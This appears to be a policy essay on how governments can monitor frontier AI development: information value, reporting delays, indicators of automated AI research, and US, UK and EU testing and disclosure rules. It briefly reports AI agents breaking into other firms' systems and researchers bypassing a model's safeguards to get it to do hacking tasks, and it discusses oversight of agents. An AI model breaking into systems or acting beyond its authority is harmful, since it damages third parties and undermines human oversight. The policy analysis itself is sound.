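Suppose a government must decide whether to require a precaution for a new kind of model. Without the precaution, a dangerous model does harm worth 500. The precaution costs 20 and prevents all of that harm, so it is worth taking whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4%, since 4% of 500 is 20. The government can also run a free test that catches 80% of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones.

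If an official thinks the chance of danger is 10%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50, so without a test the official takes the precaution, at a cost of 20. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones. Precautions for those 170 models would cost 3,400, and the 20 dangerous models that the test missed would do harm worth 10,000. The total is 13,400, or 13.4 per model, so the test saves 6.6 per model compared with always taking the precaution.

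Without a test, an official who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1% would take no precautions, at an expected cost of 5 per model. At that rate, 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the test flags 8 of them along with 99 safe ones. The precautions cost 2,140 and the two missed models cost 1,000, or about 3.1 per model, so the test saves about 1.9 per model.

An official who starts with a 30% or a 0.1% estimate of danger gains nothing from the test, because the result wouldn't change the decision. At 30%, the chance of danger is still 8.7% after a model passes, because 60 of every 690 models that pass are dangerous, so the official takes the precaution whatever the result. At 0.1%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so the official would ignore them all.

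| Believed chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected cost | Best choice with the test | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Take the precaution | 20 | Take it whatever the result | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | Take the precaution | 20 | Follow the test | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| 4% | Either | 20 | Follow the test | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 5 | Follow the test | 3.1 | 1.9 |
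| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.5 | Do nothing whatever the result | 0.5 | 0 |

Information is useful only to people whose decision it could change, and most useful to those who are undecided. With these figures, the test is useful to anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 0.5% and 16%.

A better test would be useful to more people. If it caught 99% of dangerous models, the official who starts at 30% would trust a pass and save about 11. The official who starts at 0.1% needs a cheaper precaution instead. If it cost 2, this official too would act on an alarm, but would save only 0.2. People who are already worried should therefore ask for tests that miss very few dangerous models, and sceptics should ask for cheaper precautions.

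The test can also end a dispute over whether to act. Without it, the official who puts the risk at 10% wants the precaution and the official who puts it at 1% doesn't. After an alarm, their estimates rise to 47% and 7.5%, both high enough to justify acting. After a pass, the estimates fall to 2.4% and 0.2%, and both officials would do nothing. The two agree on what to do after either result, even though they still disagree about the danger, which makes the test very useful to a government whose members hold both views.

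Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and a restriction might make things worse. These are good reasons not to let such a calculation decide whether to restrict AI. It is more useful for judging whether a proposed test is worth running, because it shows the range of probability estimates for which the test would be useful, and nobody has to settle on one estimate first. But the calculation requires the test's rates of misses and false alarms, which researchers have yet to establish for most tests of frontier models.

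### What does a late report miss?

The value of a result also depends on when it arrives. Suppose a report describes what models could do three months ago. If their ability doubles every seven months, it is now about 1.35 times what the report describes, but if it doubles every month, it is eight times.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. The Institute for Progress put the doubling time for software engineering at roughly seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's chart as it stood before November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues then updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom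 America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that needs judgment.

| Doubling time | Growth missed by a report three months late | Delay that would keep the missed growth to 1.35 times |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.35 times | Three months |
| Four months | 1.7 times | About seven weeks |
| One month | 8 times | About 13 days |

These figures may exaggerate how quickly a report on practical effects goes out of date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI completes in real work at these companies are much shorter than the tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected from METR's chart.

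Monitors can reduce delays in reporting. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. When the findings came out, the earliest information was about 12 weeks old and the latest was about a week old. Even if ability doubled every month, it would grow only about 1.2 times during a one-week delay.

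### Would monitoring be too slow in a fast world?

Even a quick report doesn't help if nobody has time to act on it. Suppose hospitals need six months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack. If AI's hacking ability doubles every seven months, they need a warning when models reach about 55% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every month, they need the warning at less than 2%. A model that weak might look harmless, and if analysts raised the alarm every time they saw one, people would soon stop listening to them.

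One reply is to watch the causes of progress as well as the results. Companies order chips and build data centers long before they train a model on them, and they give AI more of their research work before the resulting models appear. The Institute for Progress, which expects that any acceleration could come with little warning, also wants CAISI to place staff inside the leading developers. *The Closing Window* suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. People on site can report a change the same day, and rules set in advance can shorten the time it takes to decide how to respond.

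These measures would work much better if AI ability doubled every four months than if it doubled every month. In the faster case, no reporting schedule would give the hospitals their six months. Monitoring would then be useful mainly for telling a government when to slow development, and the employees' letter points out that the tools for slowing it don't yet exist. The case for monitoring if AI advances that quickly therefore depends on building those tools too.

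### Does monitoring become an excuse to wait?

Politicians who don't want to act can always ask for another study, and *The Closing Window* warns that this could be fatal because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Experts can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training what a system will be able to do. Governments might not learn that they had passed a threshold until afterwards. Barnett therefore wants them to act early instead of waiting for clearer evidence. Winter and Bullock, who are much more optimistic about AI, similarly argue that because institutions take so long to build, a government that starts when the risks are unmistakable will probably finish too late.

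A promise to monitor is a good reason to wait only if the result will arrive while the response still works. Suppose, in the invented example, that the test takes so long that a precaution taken after it prevents only half the harm. For the official who puts the risk at 10%, waiting now has an expected cost of 33.4, compared with 20 for acting at once. For the official who puts it at 1%, even an alarm no longer justifies the precaution, because it would cost 20 and prevent an expected harm of about 19. Neither gains anything from the test, so they disagree again about what to do.

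Narayanan and Kapoor give the strongest reason for waiting anyway. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would apply this to a requirement to have a licence to build AI models, for example, but not to public spending on defence against AI-assisted attacks.

Their principle and Barnett's warning are compatible for many of the steps governments face now. Recording where large stocks of chips are, studying ways to verify an agreement and talking to China restrict almost nobody and may be much harder if governments wait, so these steps don't require proof of danger. A ban on large training runs needs much stronger evidence because it would restrict a great deal.

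Some proposals fall in between. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large data centers, where governments could keep track of the chips. This would keep the option of restraint open, but it would also put more power in the hands of a few companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider one of the main dangers of AI. A government deciding on such a measure has to take a side, even if it calls the measure preparation.

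### Could monitoring lead to needless restriction?

If AI turns out to be less dangerous than many fear, an office set up to look for danger may keep reporting it anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on powerful models to escalate because the techniques for building them are widely known and other developers catch up within months. A government that tries to keep an ability out of circulation will therefore have to control more and more, from open-weight models to the publication of research. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

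Events in 2026 give this worry some support. The Commerce Department's improvised order against Anthropic in June became a precedent within weeks. Officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The invented example shows how this can go wrong. When the chance of danger is 0.1%, the sensible official ignores the test and accepts an expected loss of 0.5. An official who feels obliged to act on every alarm would take the precaution for about one model in ten, nearly always needlessly. The total expected loss would rise to about 2.1, so this official would decide better without the test. A staged rule, like the one suggested for cryptography, would reduce this waste by requiring an independent check before any expensive action.

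Going without monitoring wouldn't prevent restrictions on AI. The Institute for Progress fears that if serious harm surprised an unprepared government, public anger would push the government into crude measures, such as the ban on AI data centers that some politicians have proposed. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective action. Both want officials to learn about problems early enough to use milder remedies.

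Monitoring can also help to end a restriction if somebody looks for evidence that would justify lifting it. When officials limit access to a model because it might help hackers, they could state what result would persuade them to lift the limit and set a date for checking. They could then compare the attacks that follow with the number of hospitals and small businesses that lost a useful defensive tool.

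## What does an analyst need to know?

An analyst can do more with a question such as "How many day-long research tasks can this company's best model finish without help?" than with an instruction to "understand frontier AI", because the analyst knows what to count and whom to ask, and can ask again next month.

Barnett and Scher have collected about 400 questions on AI governance, and they acknowledge that many are still a step or two away from being research projects. One question is how to measure the American lead in AI. To answer it, an analyst would have to choose a set of tests, obtain scores for the best American and foreign models, including unreleased ones, and work out how many months of progress the gap in scores represents.

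The table below divides the subject into six parts. The suggested intervals depend on how quickly each figure changes and how soon someone might need to act on it.

| Subject | Indicator | Who holds the data | How often to refresh it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: chips, power, money, staff, data and methods | Working chips and power supply at each developer, and the share that goes to training | Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities and the developers | Quarterly | Whether better methods are getting more out of the same chips |
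| Capabilities | Scores on a fixed set of difficult tasks, for the best internal model and the best public one | Developers, and outside testers once a model is public | With each major model, including unreleased ones | How well a model copes with work that has no clear right answer |
| Automated AI research | Share of research tasks that AI finishes unaided, and the company's rate of progress | Developers | Monthly | How much of any speed-up AI caused |
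| Safeguards and incidents | Share of internal AI activity that the company monitors; number and severity of incidents | Developers, and the owners of any systems that their models break into | Within days for incidents, quarterly for monitoring | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Security against theft | How far hired experts get when they try to steal a model, and how long they go unnoticed | Developers, cloud companies and security agencies | Twice a year, and after major changes | Whether a more skilled thief has already succeeded |
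| Adoption and effects | Use by task and industry, revenue, and reported harms | Developers, their customers, statistical offices and the police | Monthly for use, quarterly for effects | Whether AI caused a change that came at the same time |

### Inputs and unreleased models

Chips and power are the easiest inputs to count, because they are bulky and have to be bought from a supplier. But an analyst who counted only these would have missed the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

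Analysts also need to know about training methods. One useful unit is effective compute, which counts an improvement in method as if it were extra chips. If a new technique lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute, the company's effective compute has doubled. The Institute for Progress wants companies to report their progress in this unit and to say how much came from each source, such as better data or new algorithms.

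Total compute also does not show how a company divides it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking skills. The restrictions affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the following week, the compute for Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the compute for other models rose by 17.2%. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone watching the data centers' electricity use would probably not have noticed any restriction.

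Analysts tracking capabilities struggle to get scores for models that only the developer can use. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Its documentation for a public model, Haiku 5.5, had put the recent acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9 times, and Infobae reports that METR attributed the difference to the newer, unreleased models in its data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone might fit a single jump, at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. The difference matters to officials, who can adjust once to a single jump but will have less and less time to prepare if the acceleration lasts.

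Companies can solve this problem by letting outsiders test their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The analyst should ask such testers for a range as well as a score. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. But the range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

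### Safeguards, theft and adoption

Companies can measure their work on safety much more easily than its results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports that the company's documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after the company's agents broke into other firms' systems in July, so the increase is partly a response to the break-ins. An analyst would learn more from the share of the agents' activity that somebody checks. Without that figure, an analyst can't tell whether a low number of incidents means that the models behave well or that the company isn't looking for problems.

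Thieves may want a company's research ideas as well as its weights, because a rival who learns a training method can use it on its own model. The Institute for Progress expects that as companies automate research, both will become more valuable to foreign intelligence services, competitors, and AI agents trying to improve their own abilities. To test its defences, a company can plant a dummy file and hire experts to try to steal it. The test can expose weaknesses to fix, but a failed attempt shows only that those particular experts could not steal the file in the time they had.

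Developers publish some figures on adoption. OpenAI reports more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tracks the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 that revenue was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. Revenue is worth watching because customers seldom keep paying for something useless and because companies spend much of it on more compute. But an official who wants to know about fraud or lost jobs has to look at police reports and employment statistics, and then work out what part AI played.

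### Five categories of information about automated research

The Institute for Progress wants companies to disclose much more about automated AI research. Its August 2026 proposal drew on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and by the Elasticity Institute. It has five categories:

- general measures of AI progress, such as how well internal models handle long or messy tasks, and how much compute, data and better algorithms each contribute;
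- the abilities that AI research requires, from debugging code to choosing hypotheses and managing a team;
- what each company is doing, including its research staff, the compute it spends on experiments designed by AI and by people, how often people review the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones;
- how companies manage the risks, and any incidents;
- the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

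These categories are about automated research, so they leave out theft and barely cover adoption. American law requires hardly any public disclosure in the first three categories.

The institute would publish most of this information, arguing that leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical measures. Anthropic is more cautious. It removed from METR's public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

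The two positions are easier to reconcile for some items than for others. A competitor can't build a better model from knowing that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of a certain kind of task, but a description of the techniques behind a speed-up could help it a great deal. Companies could publish the success rates and show the techniques to a government office in confidence.

### How much AI do researchers use?

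In autumn 2026, several groups measured how far companies had automated AI research, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's November report helps sort them by separating the inputs to research, the research process and the better models that result.

One input is the use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days of work every day, 11 times as much as in May.

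These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much they get done with it. Counts of code have the same weakness. The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Opinion polls are not much better. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

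Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time on a project goes to human work and half to waiting for experiments. If AI speeds up the human work 12-fold and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 54% as long as before, so it moves only about 1.8 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come mostly from reducing the wait for experiments.

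OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. This is better than asking staff how much faster they are, because they have to weigh the agents against something else they value, though the trade was hypothetical.

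### How many tasks can AI finish alone?

OpenAI's task-completion figures concern the process of research. According to its September report, an AI classifier examined what researchers had asked agents to do, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. It then calculated success rates, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

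These are tasks that somebody needed done, so they are more persuasive than a benchmark. But researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that a change in their choices may explain part of the improvement. For example, if agents got equal numbers of monitoring tasks and model-serving tasks, their overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers then delegated three monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers can also trust a better agent with harder work, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

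An analyst could avoid this problem by asking OpenAI to run each new model on the same sample of old tasks. It would also help to know how much supervision the agents need. OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Can AI come up with the ideas?

A company could automate most of its programming and still depend on people to decide what to try. An independent group could test whether people are still needed for this by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The test would be fair only if the model's training data contained nothing about the human method.

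AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' human authors reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them because of poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and in one case stopped after spending less than half the budget. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so it can't give a reliable failure rate and is more useful for showing how the agents failed.

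AI has done better when given a number to improve. The Institute for Progress cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. That project also required the models to propose and test hypotheses, so they can do more than follow instructions. They seem to have more trouble when nobody can define a good result precisely.

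OpenAI's researchers describe a gradual increase in AI's contribution to their ideas. The staff who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Interviews like these depend on the researchers' memory and modesty, but nobody has found a better way to learn where an idea came from.

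### Are the models improving faster?

If AI is speeding up research, better models should eventually arrive sooner. OpenAI prefers to look for this in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress by testing the model on text that they kept out of its training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

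L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms). At a loss of 0.76, the probability is about 47%.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the company's models began solving major open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027, and expects further "transformative" abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

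In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would need almost three years to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

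But a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly progressed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so almost any recovery would look dramatic. The company's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but the loss doesn't measure those gains. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

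There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own codebase, and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. Companies' losses are also hard to compare because they use different test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to Microsoft's AI chief. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so analysts can at least compare the two companies' trends.

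An analyst cannot conclude from a faster fall in loss that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to years of research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### What do the capability indexes show?

Those scores for GPT-4o and o3 come from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number so analysts can compare models that were given different tests. Unlike the loss, the index includes the effects of reinforcement learning and reasoning.

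The index shows far less than a sevenfold acceleration. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is only 17% faster. Anthropic's version shows its models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

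Some of the confusion comes from the word "acceleration", because whether progress has accelerated depends on the starting point. Epoch AI found that three of four measures, including its own index, had sped up compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onwards. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and have been improving two to three times as fast as other models. An analyst who starts in late 2024, when reasoning models had already appeared, may see no further speed-up in the same data.

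According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the loss and the indexes show different trends for 2026 because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. For example, if developers got most of their gains in 2025 from longer reasoning and most of their gains in 2026 from better pretraining, the indexes could rise steadily while the loss suddenly began to fall. The hypothesis appears in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

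### What could an analyst conclude?

The results conflict less than they first seem to, because they describe different parts of the work. AI can do more of a company's routine tasks even if people still come up with the best ideas. Pretraining can improve suddenly while overall ability stays on trend.

An analyst could say with reasonable confidence that AI now does a large and growing share of the well-defined work in AI research. OpenAI's task records, its spending figures and METR's interviews at Anthropic all support this, although the companies supplied most of the data. The analyst could say with less confidence that AI has made Anthropic's progress substantially faster. That claim is based on one company, on evidence the public can't see, and on an index of easily checked tasks that may exaggerate the gain.

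OpenAI's falling loss is good evidence that its pretraining has improved, but poor evidence of automation. The two rejected papers suggest that AI agents could not yet replace the people who decide which ideas to pursue, although two cases are too few to be sure. This finding could soon be out of date, since companies have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell.

The combined evidence justifies monthly reporting and a threshold agreed in advance, but it doesn't show that AI research can keep accelerating without people. To find out whether that is changing, an analyst would want three things that nobody outside the companies now has: success rates on a fixed set of tasks, index scores that include every unreleased model, and a record of how much compute went into each one.

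### Signs to watch for

The levels in this table are proposals, and officials should revise them as better data arrive. A single sign would be a reason to ask the company for details. If several signs appeared together, at least one of them in independent data, the officials responsible should meet to examine the evidence.

| Sign | Source | Level that should raise concern | Innocent explanation |
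|---|---|---|---|
| Agents finish long research tasks alone | Company task records | 80% of a fixed set of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 35% of a changing set in October 2026 | The tasks, or their solutions, have entered the training data |
| AI supplies the main ideas | Outside interviews with research staff | Staff credit AI with at least half of the core ideas behind a new model | Staff find it hard to divide the credit for joint work |
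| AI invents a training method | Tests by independent groups | Two models match a human method that they have not seen | The method was an easy one, or had leaked |
| Loss falls faster than compute can explain | Company training records | Two new models in a row do much better than their compute would predict | People found a better method, or the company changed its test data |
| Overall ability rises faster | Epoch AI's index, plus scores for unreleased models | Twice the earlier rate for six months, at more than one company | A one-off jump from a new technique, or a change in the benchmarks |
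| Internal models pull away from public ones | Confidential tests of both | A lead of more than six months, and growing | Safety testing or a shortage of chips has delayed a release |
| People review less of the AI's work | Company monitoring records | Agents start most large experiments without human approval | The experiments are routine, and automatic checks cover them |

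## How does a government learn what companies in its own country are building?

Developers hold most of the figures an analyst wants, so a government has to get them from the companies. It can test models before release, pass laws that require disclosure and incident reports, protect employees who come forward, or put its own staff inside the companies. American federal officials rely mainly on testing, which is voluntary for developers.

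### Testing before release

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

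These tests show officials more than a customer could see. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, if the model refused to write attack code, officials couldn't tell whether it was able to. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. Officials and the developer learn the results, sometimes before release, but the public has no right to them. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

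A company can still withhold a great deal, because it decides which models to submit and when. Testing a finished model also can't show how much of the company's research is done by AI, or what its agents did last month. A company can also decline to take part at all, since CAISI has no permanent basis in law and cannot compel companies to participate. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta had no agreement in late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models.

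Testers also miss problems. The Commerce Department already had its agreement with Anthropic when it ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 in June. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. Whoever was right, the warning seems to have come from another company, days after release.

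### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government a second route to unreleased models, with the NSA in the leading role. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

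The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but officials may get longer. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1. Officials could start testing on August 2, 60 days before the public release. But if the company plans to keep the model for its own researchers, there is no release date from which to count back 30 days. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being able to design a virus or automate AI research.

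The length of the window was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected the May draft hours before he was due to sign it.

Under the final order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created one anyway. It cites the June order against Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI widened only after the government agreed in July.

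A company that has watched a rival lose its main product overnight has a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily. This pressure probably gets officials more access than the order alone would. But it gives them no legal right to any particular information, and it could disappear under a president less willing to use it.

Outsiders can't tell how well the framework works because the White House decided to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests copying the export rules for encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that made a product subject to export controls but kept its assessment methods classified. If it did the same for AI,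 developers would know when to come forward, and Congress could ask why a developer had not.

Officials told American companies at a closed meeting on August 4 that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government can still download such a model once it is released and test it without permission, as CAISI did this year with two Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But by then anyone else can download it too. If the exemption also covers American models, a company in California could publish the weights of a powerful system without showing it to officials first.

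### Britain's access

UK AISI also depends on companies' goodwill, because no British law requires developers to submit models. It had nonetheless tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress lists it, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organizations that reported hacking incidents involving AI models in 2026.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the June order gives the US government a role in choosing who gets early access to a covered model. In August, Axios could not determine whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British testers could therefore lose early access to a model even if its developer wanted them to have it.

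### Disclosure and incident laws

A law can require information from companies that would not volunteer it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives companies less time to report incidents.

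The European Union requires information earlier. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since training can take months, the Commission may hear about a model before it is finished. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

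| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large companies | Much the same companies | Developers of models above 10^25 operations on the European market |
| Routine information | Public framework, a public report with each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Public framework and reports on new models | Notice within two weeks of expecting to pass the threshold, and a confidential report by the time the model goes on sale |
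| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal deployment | Covered by the framework and the summaries | Covered by the framework | Partly covered, but a model that never reaches the market may escape |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

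Companies write the frameworks themselves and can keep them general. SB 53 also lets them redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, although they must explain each type of redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

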